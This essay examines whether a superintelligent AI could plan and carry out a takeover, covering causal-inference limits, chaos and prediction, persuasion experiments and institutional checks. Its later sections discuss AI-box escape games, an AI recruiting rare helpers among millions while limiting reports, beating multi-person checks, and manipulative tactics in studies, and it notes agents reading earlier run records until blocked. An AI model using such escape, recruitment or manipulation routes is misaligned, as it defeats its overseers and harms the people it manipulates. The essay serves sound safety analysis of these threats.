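More observation can't always reveal what causes what, a limit that the computer scientist Judea Pearl is known for explaining. Suppose you can watch two lamps but not touch them. Each is on half the time, and they match 90% of the time. Lamp A may be controlling lamp B through a faulty connection, lamp B may be controlling lamp A in the same way, or a hidden timer may be controlling both.

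If the lamps respond instantly, all three arrangements can produce exactly the same percentages. A superintelligence could watch for a million years without learning which was correct. The reason is that any pattern between two things can be written in either order:

P(*a*, *b*) = P(*a*) × P(*b* given *a*) = P(*b*) × P(*a* given *b*).

Now suppose you switch lamp A on yourself and keep it on. If A controls B, B will be on 90% of the time. Otherwise B will still be on half the time. In that case, you can keep B on and watch A to find out whether B controls A or a timer controls both. Pearl calls this an intervention. It works because your hand replaces whatever normally controls the lamp.

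The limit applies only to some causal structures. The order of events and additional variables often help identify causes. If rain and a garden sprinkler are unrelated to each other but both tend to go with wet grass, the wet grass probably doesn't cause them. Natural events such as eclipses can also serve as experiments. Astronomers have learned what stars are made of without touching one, although they did it by comparing starlight with light from substances that chemists had heated in laboratories.

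An AI with access to humanity's written knowledge would have the results of many interventions like these. Pearl's limit would apply mainly to questions nobody had tested, such as how a particular official would respond to a particular offer.

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can discover laws that aren't already written down anywhere. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws. An AI system had up to 24 hours to experiment in each world with a few instruments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world and all but one in a world of causal relationships. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the causal relationships but only two of the chemical laws. In the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three laws.

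These scores are somewhat generous, because ARIA counted the best of three attempts and did not penalise wrong laws. But scores had risen sharply over six months, and stronger models than these two now exist. The results are good evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat laws it has read about. They also show that the models available in mid-2026 could miss a simple law even when free to experiment. In early runs, some agents read the records of previous attempts instead of experimenting, until the researchers blocked their access.

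Some AI systems already intervene in the physical world. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, physicists at Yale let Claude control the laser pulses fired at a rubidium atom and collect the results, which it can do because people connected it to the laser. One night of this can produce as much as a week of human work, though many other experiments take far longer.

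### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of how much an AI can infer from training data that doesn't contain the answer. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (February 2026), he would train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count an AI that succeeded as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

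Einstein's success supports Yudkowsky to some extent, because very little evidence pointed to general relativity. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how secure Newton's theory seemed. Experiments had confirmed one of its assumptions to one part in a billion, and the only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. An AI that only tried to fit the data better would have had almost no error to correct, and might also have proposed Vulcan. Einstein was troubled by a conflict between theories. In Newton's theory gravity acted directly across a distance, while the newer theory of electromagnetism worked through fields. The evidence he needed was mostly evidence that other physicists had already turned into equations.

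Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, concludes that language models can work out the consequences of assumptions but are "structurally incapable" of the creative leap to new ones. The history of one theory can't establish such a general limit. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that the deepest theories often begin where data are scarce or misunderstood, and that AI still lacks the skill of asking the right questions. Their table of discoveries in physics has a question mark where an AI-invented mathematical framework would go.

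The choice of 1911 also makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and by 1907 he had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. An AI trained on everything up to 1911 could read about both, so it would already have some of the hardest ideas. Much of the remaining work was a search for the right mathematics. Einstein and Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations by 1913 but rejected them because of a mistake, which delayed the theory by two years. Zahavy thinks current AI could plausibly find and fix such errors.

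Researchers can't run the test by asking a modern AI to forget what it knows because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns, such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge. Hiding names is not enough either, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found with an open model from OpenAI. The model had to choose which of two rival explanations was a true reinterpretation of the evidence. One pair was dark energy and "grey dust", which would each explain why distant exploding stars look faint. The model chose correctly in 8 of 12 attempts with the names visible and 5 of 12 with them hidden. Across all the cases, it did no better than guessing when the names were hidden. Relativity was the exception, because the model could recognise Einstein's formula whatever the symbols were called.

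The alternative is to train a new model only on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) introduced a small model of this kind, GPT-1914. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) presented TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented talkie in *Introducing talkie*.

| Model | Last year of text | Parameters | Training text |
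|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 774 million | 26.5 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

None of these models has derived general relativity. The largest, talkie, cannot be tested this way because physicists had been writing about the theory for 15 years by 1930. Levine and colleagues tried something similar by giving versions of talkie a few examples of computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, and asking for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models sometimes succeeded, but only with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model did infer something about a subject absent from its training text,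 but the inference was very small.

Computers make so many mistakes transcribing scans of old pages that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from the result as from a human transcription. The training text can also contain later facts, for example in a modern introduction to an old book. Despite careful filtering, talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its training text was also mainly in English, while Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German.

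Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far less capable than the AI that now solves research problems in physics. If it failed the 1911 test, the most likely reason would be that it was too weak, so we would learn little from the failure about what a superintelligence could infer. A success would be much more informative, as long as the training data included nothing written after 1911.

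Physicists are still looking for a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, so nobody has to hide the answer to that problem. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal, developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the proposal covers space without matter, recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and reproduces a known formula for black holes. Other physicists had mixed reactions, and the critic Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt.

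Even if the mathematics is right, the proposal is only one of several candidate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity. Science 2.0 argues that physicists lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. A superintelligence might propose better candidates, and might notice a test that people had overlooked in existing data. If those data don't contain the answer, someone will have to build an instrument to collect the data needed.

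## How far can the future be predicted?

A mastermind has to know what will happen next as well as what is true now. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. It could calculate everything that would ever happen, and "the future, as the past, would be present in its eyes". If the world were this predictable, a clever enough AI could plan a whole campaign and then simply carry it out.

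Heninger and Johnson answer Laplace with chaos theory. A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially, so that most of what you knew soon becomes useless. Laplace's intelligence would need exact measurements, which nobody can make. With approximate measurements, you can forecast a chaotic system well for a while and then hardly at all. Heninger and Johnson put the limit for weather at about ten days, after which a detailed simulation does worse than the historical average for that place. Thinking harder doesn't help beyond that point, because the measurements don't contain the information needed.

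### A game of pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) worked out the limit for a simplified pinball machine. Three round discs stand in a triangle, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two discs is 5 cm.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*. Because the disc is curved, the ball hits a spot where the surface faces a slightly different way, turned by an angle of at least *d*/*R* (in radians). The bounce doubles this angle, just as tilting a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, it is off by at least

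*L* × 2*d*/*R* = (2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*.

Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody could say whether the ball would hit or miss the next disc. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

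This conclusion assumes that nobody could ever place or measure the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, which isn't quite right. Gravitational-wave detectors already measure movements of heavy mirrors that are far smaller than that. The real limit comes from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which AI Impacts discusses in an appendix to the pinball argument. The uncertainty in an object's position times the uncertainty in its momentum can't be less than *ħ*/2, where *ħ* is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Momentum is mass times velocity, so the heavier the object, the more precisely it can have both a position and a velocity. For a ball of mass *m* that moves freely for a time *t*, the uncertainty in position has a lower limit of roughly √(*ħt*/*m*). For an 80-gram ball over one second, this is

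√(1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ × 1 ÷ 0.08) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres,

or nearly three million times smaller than an atom.

The number of bounces before an error *d* grows to the radius of a disc is log(*R*/*d*) ÷ log 5. An initial error of a millimetre gives about two bounces, a thousandth of a millimetre gives six, an atom's width gives 12, and the quantum limit gives 21. Going from an atom's width to the quantum limit takes nearly three million times more precision but adds only nine bounces. Heninger and Johnson call this a logarithmic return, meaning here that each additional bounce takes five times as much precision as the one before. The mistake about the atom changes the maximum number of predictable bounces, but there is still a maximum.

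### Steering instead of predicting

Good pinball players catch the ball with a flipper, send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper, and keep it away from the parts of the board where it moves chaotically, rather than trying to predict 12 bounces. Heninger describes this strategy but still concludes that chaos limits how skilled a player can be. In the discussion below *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, several readers objected that his argument establishes a limit only on prediction, not on skill. One of them quoted a remark that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired.

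The pinball figures show why steering the ball is so much easier than predicting its path. Suppose a player can place the ball only to within a millimetre. Left alone, the error grows to 5 mm after one bounce and 25 mm after two, and the player has lost track of the ball. If the player can nudge the ball back to within a millimetre of the right path after every bounce, the error never exceeds 5 mm. This kind of correction, called feedback, needs a good forecast of only one bounce. One reader gave the example of experimental fusion reactors, which hold extremely chaotic hot gas in place with control systems that are fast but not very clever.

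Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried to weaken a simulated storm. Once an hour for 72 hours, a program could remove some water vapour from the air just above the sea, using slightly inaccurate measurements of the storm and looking only one hour ahead. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, including some in which the program changed only small patches of air about 250 km from the storm's centre. The program failed in the most restricted version. Nobody could do this to a real storm now, because it would mean cutting evaporation by perhaps 25% to 50% in patches of sea that keep moving. But the result suggests that someone could steer a chaotic system without being able to predict it far ahead.

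Steering requires repeated action and up-to-date information, however. The program had 72 chances to act and received fresh measurements from throughout the storm every hour. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story that circulates among people who worry about AI, in which the AI is shut in a box and can only talk. It says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends in the AI's victory. Chaos makes this story absurd because the AI would have to predict the whole chain, since it can't see what happens after its remark or correct anything that goes wrong.

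A more believable mastermind would stay in touch with its helpers and adjust the plan. But every message is another chance for someone to notice, and the AI can correct the plan only as often as events allow. If a committee meets once a month, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its members can still influence only one decision a month.

Opponents can correct errors too. A government that notices a change it dislikes will try to reverse it, whereas a pinball has no preferences about where it goes. Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a guard rolls dice to decide when to patrol, no burglar, however clever, can predict the next patrol from the guard's habits. The burglar could still bribe the guard or watch the building, so this limit, like the one in tic-tac-toe, holds only while the rules stay fixed.

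The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much. If planning needs prediction, and chaos makes prediction impossible, then people shouldn't be able to plan either, yet they do. Showing that an AI couldn't do much better would require evidence that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. According to the essay, there is no good reason to believe this. Heninger and Johnson don't claim it either. They accept that people can sometimes control a chaotic system or redesign it to remove the chaos, and they doubt Barak and Edelman's view that humans with AI helpers could keep up with a superintelligence.

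### Chaos in the brain

A mastermind would most need to predict human behaviour. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence that brains are chaotic. Single neurons can fire regularly or chaotically depending on the conditions. In a small network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the network's state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. The human retina responds the same way to every flash of a slowly flashing light, but its response becomes chaotic at more than 15 flashes a second. Across the whole brain, chaos is clear during epileptic seizures, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise.

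If chaos in the brain magnifies errors all the way up from single atoms, no copy of a person's brain could keep thinking the same thoughts as the original for more than about a second. This would rule out one method of manipulation people sometimes attribute to a superintelligence, which is to simulate someone exactly, try thousands of sentences on the simulation, and then say the one that worked. It is unknown whether the errors grow that far. They would stop growing if the small differences averaged out at some level between atoms and thoughts, as the movements of single air molecules average out into a steady temperature.

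Researchers at the Japanese institute RIKEN (2024) built a model of how this averaging could work. They gave a chaotic network of artificial neurons information about where an object was. The neurons fired at irregular moments, but how often each one fired over a longer period could still carry information about the object's position. This is only a model, but it shows that a system can be fairly dependable overall even when its parts behave chaotically.

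People also often predict one another without simulating anyone's neurons. You can be nearly sure that a colleague will come to work on Monday without knowing what they will be thinking on the way. Groups are even easier to predict. If 2% of people usually answer a charity's letter, and the charity writes to 10,000 people who decide independently, it can expect between about 170 and 230 answers without knowing who will send them. Chaos in the brain is therefore little obstacle to a plan that needs some people to agree. It could matter more to a plan that needs a particular official to agree on a particular day, though even then a good guess might be enough.

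### Calculations that take too long

Some predictions would take too long to calculate, even with perfect data. Suppose a driver wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years. With 30 cities it would need about 140 trillion years. A faster method from the 1960s finds the shortest route through 30 cities in roughly a trillion steps, or about a quarter of an hour at the same speed. But the work still roughly doubles with each extra city, so with a few dozen more the calculation would again take too long.

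As of early December 2026, nobody knew whether a fundamentally faster method exists. This is part of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think the answer is no. If they are right, a superintelligence would have no fast method for finding the best route on every possible map.

That limit would be weaker than it sounds, because it concerns the worst cases. Many real maps are much easier than the hardest ones, and a driver rarely needs the shortest route. As long as a detour is never shorter than going straight, a fast method from 1976 always finds a route at most 50% longer than the best one, and in practice programs usually come much closer. One reader of the pinball post cited the claim that such problems prove AI "can't be dangerous" as an example of a bad argument.

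For some problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. Suppose a planner has a long list of conditions. Each condition concerns three different yes-or-no choices and is met if at least one of them goes the right way. Tossing a coin for each choice will meet seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than this on every list, even when some set of choices would meet all the conditions. This limit again applies only to the worst lists, and human planners face it too.

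Defenders benefit most from hard problems when they can choose the problem, as code designers do. Even then they have to choose well, as HAWK's designers found.

Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes an even stricter limit, in which physical systems are unpredictable in principle. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that an idealised ball bouncing among suitably shaped obstacles could imitate any computer program. Turing had proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, so no general method can tell whether the ball will ever reach a given spot, even if its starting position is known exactly. However, Moore's ball needs infinite precision, so we can learn little from it about how well anyone could predict real objects.

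### How far AI has moved the frontier

Weather forecasting is a good case for studying how far ahead prediction can reach, because it has decades of records and a well-known theoretical limit. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) published results for an AI model that predicts the path, strength and winds of hurricanes. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, an improvement that would normally take about a decade. Google reports that the underlying weather model was already 10–20% better than its predecessor.

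According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), DeepMind's model predicted from the start which part of the Florida coast Hurricane Isaias would hit in October 2026, while conventional models at first forecast that the storm would head towards Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence, but the model had also been among the best throughout the 2025 season. Forecasters still combine several models. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center warns that a single model can "wildly flip" its forecast from one run to the next.

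Physics-based weather models calculate how air and heat move, while AI models learn patterns from about 40 years of past weather. By an earlier estimate, forecasting from records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but that assumed the much cruder method of finding a past day almost identical to today.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, suggest another reason for the AI models' success. Weather records leave out small, fast movements of air, where errors grow fastest. An AI model trained on such records learns the average effect of these movements without following each one, so its errors grow more slowly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of a model called Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward an hour at a time gave them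 for only 2.0 days. Some of this difference may arise because the hourly version builds on its own output 24 times as often. But a simpler simulated system showed the same pattern, and its forecasts were about seven times worse when the model had learned from complete data.

These results are evidence against applying a limit calculated for one method to all methods. A forecaster predicting next week's storms can ignore most of what the air is doing, just as a pinball player can ignore most of the board. The AI models do have weaknesses, including trouble with extreme weather unlike any in their training data.

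The usual limit of about two weeks for weather forecasts goes back to a 1966 study that found errors doubling every five days in an early computer model. More recent work suggests that measuring today's weather ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days, which is another case of logarithmic returns. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used the AI model GraphCast to make retrospective forecasts of the weather in 2020, adjusting its starting data until the results matched what had happened. Errors after ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts retained some skill for 33 days.

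Vonich and Hakim needed to know the outcome to find the right starting data, so these were not real forecasts. The adjustments may also have partly made up for GraphCast's own faults. When they put the adjusted starting data into Pangu-Weather, errors fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked after four days. The experiment suggests that the two-week limit may be too low, but it doesn't show that anyone can yet forecast beyond it.

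Unlike weather, political and economic events have no agreed limit on how far ahead they can be predicted, so the best available benchmark is human performance. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI systems with people, and professional forecasters outperformed the AI systems in the earlier rounds.

A tie between bots and professionals could mean that the bots would go on to do better, or that both were close to the best anyone could do with the available information. Scores alone can't settle which, because errors near that limit barely change them. Suppose the best possible estimate for an event is 70%, and a forecaster says 60%. On the 0-to-2 scale from Tetlock's contest, this error worsens the score by an average of only 2 × (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.02 points, which is easily hidden by luck.

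The evidence suggests that hurricane forecasts are still improving, since a three-day forecast is well short of the two-week limit. For world events, comparing the answers of bots and professionals question by question would help. If both groups had the same information and made the best possible use of it, they would give almost the same probability every time. If they often disagreed, at least one group could improve. If the average of their answers was more accurate than either group's, neither could have reached the limit.

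## How far can people and institutions be manipulated?

A mastermind without a body would have to get other people to carry out its plans. If chaos in the brain rules out simulating someone exactly, the AI would have to persuade people much as they persuade one another, only better. People who argue about whether it could often treat four very different kinds of influence as one:

- Shifting someone's opinion slightly, for example on a new tax.
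- Getting someone to do something costly, such as handing over savings or breaking the law.
- Controlling one person for months or years.
- Moving an institution, such as a bank or a ministry, whose members check one another.

Researchers have measured small shifts of opinion in tens of thousands of people. They have also measured actions, but mostly ones that require little of the person. There is not much evidence about controlling a person over time. Persuasion experiments usually test people one at a time, so they are a poor guide to manipulating institutions.

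### The AI-box games

The most famous evidence in this debate comes from a role-playing game. Some people had proposed keeping a dangerous AI on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with one person. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would talk that person into releasing it, and in 2002 he offered to play the AI himself. The other player, called the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason. Yudkowsky could not offer real bribes or make real threats. Both players agreed to reveal only the result.

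Yudkowsky promised the first gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, $10 for keeping the AI in the box, and the second, David McFadzean, $20. Both let it out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three later games against people who offered to pay thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one, lost two and then stopped, so gatekeepers gave way in three of the five games. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later gatekeeper describes losing under much the same rules. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports two wins and proposes changes to Yudkowsky's rules.

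The transcripts are unpublished, so nobody can check which arguments worked or whether they would work on anyone else. The players were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and they knew that no real AI would escape. Yudkowsky's written rules also favor the AI player. A gatekeeper can't consult a friend, and if one asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If the AI offers a cure for cancer, the AI player decides whether it works. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came when the gatekeepers had a lot of money at stake. People may resist harder when giving in would cost them more, but five games are too few to tell.

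Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They count against the claim that a chat could never change the mind of someone who had firmly decided to refuse, but they can't show how often people would give in to a real AI when the consequences were real.

### Shifting an opinion

Controlled experiments give much better evidence about ordinary persuasion. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) had Americans debate an opponent online for ten minutes on topics such as whether to keep the penny. The opponent was either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

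The final version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 people. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. The true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. In the earlier version, GPT-4 without the personal information did only slightly better than people, and chance could easily explain the difference.

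The human debaters had no particular reason to try hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their main experiment, which involved 1,242 people, quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers followed Claude's suggestion 67.5% of the time and a human's 59.9% of the time. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, this fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over human persuaders, though it was better at misleading quiz takers.

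The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political positions, and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect of a conversation is the difference in average agreement between these people and a control group that nobody tried to persuade.

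Hackenburg and colleagues could see what made a model more persuasive, because they varied one thing at a time:

- Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive.
- Having a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies added 2.3 points for open models.
- Ten times as much computing in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
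- Giving a model personal information added only about 0.4 points.

The small effect of personal information counts against the idea that a mastermind would find the one sentence that sways a particular person. If people differed greatly in which arguments moved them, tailoring arguments to individuals should have helped more.

The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

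These experiments compared AI with ordinary people or with no persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with experts, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, and they helped choose the topics. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

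| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | about 13.9 |

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Once the AI had to write short messages slowly, it did no better than the coached debaters, so word for word these models were about as persuasive as the best humans. A superintelligence might also choose better words, but we can't tell from this experiment how much that would help.

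Most of the effect was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that moral judgements still differed about two weeks after a conversation, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

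Not every study finds an advantage for AI. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), earlier results conflict, and differences in experimental setting explain much of the disagreement.

### Getting people to act

Persuading people is of little use to a plotter unless they also act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

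Of eight strategies, the one built on facts about the issue was the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. The AI also got most of its extra signatures from people who already supported the cause and who, like Voss's bank robbers and El Chapo's followers, had their own reasons to go along.

In the contest with experts, the AI also faced 18 fundraisers in seeking donations to Save the Children, a charity the fundraisers' firm had represented for years. Each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

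*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to the model, while others read cards that argued for the same choice. Talking to the model made people more willing to stake a small bonus on an investment plan, but it had no clear effect on whether they would give up money for a political cause or a food supplement. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in almost every comparison.

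The same study tested whether underhand methods helped. When researchers told the model to manipulate people, 30% of its replies on public policy used tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear, compared with 9% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The more manipulative version was no more effective on policy questions, but it changed more minds about supplements.

All these actions require a few minutes or a little money. Researchers can't ethically persuade someone to empty a bank account or sabotage a power station, so experiments will probably never measure the actions that matter most to the mastermind picture. A 20-point rise in petition signing doesn't imply that even one person in a thousand would commit a serious crime.

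### Controlling one person over time

Some of the best evidence about getting people to act against their own interests comes from crime. In a scam called romance-baiting, a stranger builds an emotional relationship with someone online and then takes their money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes the compounds where gangs hold trafficked workers who each manage dozens of these conversations. It also reports a seven-day experiment in which participants chatted with an AI or a human operator. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, while 18% did what the human asked.

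The experiment lasted a week, much longer than a ten-minute debate, but the request was harmless, and real scams take far more from their victims. The result suggests that AI could take over the slow work of winning trust, but it doesn't show how many people would keep complying as the demands grew.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at real conversations with chatbots. Some users adopted false beliefs that the AI had endorsed and acted on them by ending relationships, moving home or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them showed no regret. Other users sent personal messages that the AI had written and later felt the words were not their own.

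These people suffered much more than anyone in a persuasion experiment, but the AI had no evident plan for them. Encouraging a belief is easier than steering someone towards a particular act on a particular day. The study also had no control group, so it can't show what these users would have done without a chatbot. Researchers are starting to follow people for longer. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides records of 770 Italian adults who each talked to AI in four separate rounds. Others can use these records to study how influence builds up or wears off.

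### How high the ceiling might be

Liu and colleagues found evidence that people learn to resist an AI persuader. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each further question, mainly because of questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later suggestions 61% of the time, down from 73%. Human persuaders did not lose influence in the same way when they were caught. An AI that had to deceive the same people for months might lose their trust, though a cleverer one might tell fewer obvious lies.

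Outside an experiment, people can also end the conversation. In the contest with experts, researchers paid people to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and the AI faced no opponent. In an election or a business dispute, the other side would have its own arguments and probably its own AI, and the competing messages might cancel out much of the effect. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both sides relied on the same company's model, whoever controlled that model could favour one of them.

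Greater intelligence may also bring diminishing returns. The *Science* study put the persuasive effect of the leading models of the time at 10.6 points. At 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in computing, reaching 20 points would take about

10^((20 − 10.6) ÷ 1.59) ≈ 800,000

times as much computing. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and computing is not the only way to improve. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing. If volume is what persuades, though, reading speed sets a limit, because an AI can write faster than anyone can read.

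Historical cases suggest a higher limit on manipulation. Confidence tricksters have taken people's life savings, and cult leaders have persuaded followers to abandon their families and sometimes to die. An average effect of a few points is compatible with an enormous effect on a few people. But we hear about the cult leaders who succeeded, and they usually had years of personal contact with followers whom they had cut off from other opinions.

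Unlike a mask campaign, an AI wouldn't need a method that worked on most people. If one person in 10,000 would help with a scheme, an AI that approached a million people could expect to find 100 helpers. This is probably the best argument for taking manipulation seriously, because it doesn't assume that the AI has superhuman charm.

An AI that approaches many people risks being reported by those who refuse. If it had to approach 10,000 people to find its first helper, and one in 1,000 reported it, about ten people would have reported it by then. Scammers keep operating despite many more reports than that, and each report might look like another scam. But scammers can take money from almost anyone, whereas the AI might need someone with access to a particular laboratory. Being able to approach millions of people helps less when few of them could do what the AI needs.

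### Institutions that check and institutions that delegate

Institutions protect themselves partly by requiring several people to agree. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one official. If five officials decide independently, it will persuade a majority about 16% of the time and all five only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). A bank that requires two signatures on a large payment relies on the same principle.

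Real officials influence one another, which can help or hinder an AI that tries to manipulate them. An AI that won over the most respected member of a committee might win the others with no further effort. But members also talk to each other, and one who had received a strange private message could warn the rest. Yudkowsky suggested a version of the box game in which the AI could secretly approach members of a committee of gatekeepers, and they could report it to one another, but he said that other people would have to run it. Checks also fail when nobody dares to object, as happened with Putin's plan to invade Ukraine.

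An AI may not have to defeat these checks if institutions choose to give it authority. So far they have done this unevenly. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that a quarter of American businesses use AI. The rest haven't begun to delegate to it, which is a reason to expect delay. But using AI can mean anything from drafting emails to approving loans, so the share of businesses that use it doesn't measure how much authority it has.

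Utah has gone further in one narrow area by letting an AI prescribe acne treatments, with oversight that loosens in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

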